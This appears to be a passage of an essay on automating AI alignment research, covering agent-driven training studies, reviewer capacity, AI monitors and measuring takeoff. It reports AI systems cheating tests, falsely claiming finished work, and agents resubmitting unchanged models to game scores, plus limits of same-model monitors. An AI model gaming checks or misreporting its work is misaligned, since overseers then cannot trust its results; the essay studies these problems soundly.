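Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, received scores on three to five tests, and tried again. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model. Methods that clearly damaged the small model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions didn't count.

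For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea had improved the model without damaging its other abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

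The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't see a result and revise their ideas, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers were paid $150.

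In another experiment, a weaker AI helped align a stronger one, as the hopeful argument requires at every generation. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, a far smaller gap than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

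These results are good evidence that AI can do useful safety research while people can still check it. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's objection, because every failure in the study already had a test. The failures that decide the outcome may be ones nobody has thought of, in which case agents would have no score to improve. They may also be ones that appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, and agents can't make hundreds of attempts if each one takes a week.

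### More research than people can check

Even AI below human level could produce safety research that misleads people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen without any AI trying to sabotage the work. Before a company releases a new system, someone has to judge what tests of the system measure and how the evidence fits together. There is no clear way to mark these judgments right or wrong, and people often get them wrong.

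Training on human approval makes this worse because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Experiments eventually expose such mistakes in most sciences, but a company might release a dangerous AI system before anyone finds the mistakes in its alignment research.

Current systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. People can easily catch many of these errors today, but a false claim about what an experiment implies is harder to catch than a program that doesn't run.

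Sound studies can mislead too if they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, together they multiply the odds of safety by 1,024. Now suppose they all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave. The theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, all ten studies would look reassuring whether or not the system is safe. Together they can then multiply the odds by at most ten. Someone who began at even odds should be at most 91 per cent confident that the system is safe, instead of 99.9 per cent.

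The amount of research also makes checking harder. In the August study, Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods. A reviewer who spent two hours on each would need 80 forty-hour weeks to read them all. Suppose 1 per cent of AI-written studies contain a serious error and reviewers catch 95 per cent of those errors. In 100 studies, there is about a 5 per cent chance that reviewers miss a serious error. In 100,000 studies, they would miss about 50, and more if they had to hurry.

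AI can do some of the checking. A second AI might point to one suspicious line in a million lines of code, so that a person has to examine only that line. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to look for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In most of those 39, the AI had resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. But the monitor that confirmed the cases was also Claude Opus 4.8, and copies of one model may miss the same problems.

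An AI can make some decisions too quickly for anyone to approve them. An AI that adjusts a power grid a thousand times a second may understand electricity less well than an engineer does, but the engineer can only set limits beforehand and study the records afterwards. If a transformation were made up of such decisions, people could be unable to check it even though experts still understood the world better than the AI did.

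### A lead in one decisive field

Because AI's abilities are uneven, it might surpass people in one field and stay behind them in the rest. Shah and colleagues credit AlphaFold with an intuitive understanding of proteins that far exceeds any human's. Scientists can still check its predictions by measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory, so they don't need to follow how it reached them.

An AI lead in only one field could be more dangerous if that field is AI research. Situational Awareness predicts that the first systems to automate AI research will be superhuman at programming and mathematics, perhaps while they still plan and coordinate less well than people. Human experts would remain ahead in economics, politics and war, so by the stricter standard AI would not yet understand the world better than humans. But people might be unable to check the design of the next AI, and every later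 system would build on that design.

Tests help only if they reveal a problem before it does serious harm. A new AI might pass every test in the laboratory but behave differently once it controls a power grid. Understanding the grid would help people see that something had gone wrong, but perhaps too late to stop it.

### Measuring takeoff by useful safety work

Calendar time is a poor measure of how much checking people can do. In *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Kovařík, an AI safety researcher, suggests instead measuring takeoff by how much alignment work humanity can do between the arrival of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. If new tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, people could do more of this work in a short takeoff than in a long one without those tools.

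For example, 500 researchers do 1,000 years of work in a two-year takeoff. If AI makes each of them a hundred times as effective, they do the equivalent of 25,000 years of work in a six-month takeoff. By Kovařík's measure, the six-month takeoff is slower. In his more extreme example, human-level AI consists of simulated people who keep their human values, and humanity might stay in control even if the takeoff lasts only a few days.

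It is hard to decide what to count. Kovařík mentions the number of AI safety papers published during takeoff, but only as an anecdotal example. Automated researchers could produce a hundred thousand papers in a month, and the takeoff would look slow by that measure even if nobody had checked any of them. Counting only work that people can check, directly or with tools they have good reason to trust, would be more useful but much harder. Some work also can't be done a hundred times faster, such as an experiment that requires observing a system for a month.

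A commenter on the proposal also argues that it is hard to predict how much work people will do, because their capacity for work can change greatly in a crisis, as it did during the Second World War. The commenter adds that no one knows how much work alignment requires. The 25,000 years of work in the example would be more than enough if alignment needed 5,000, but far too little if it needed 100,000.
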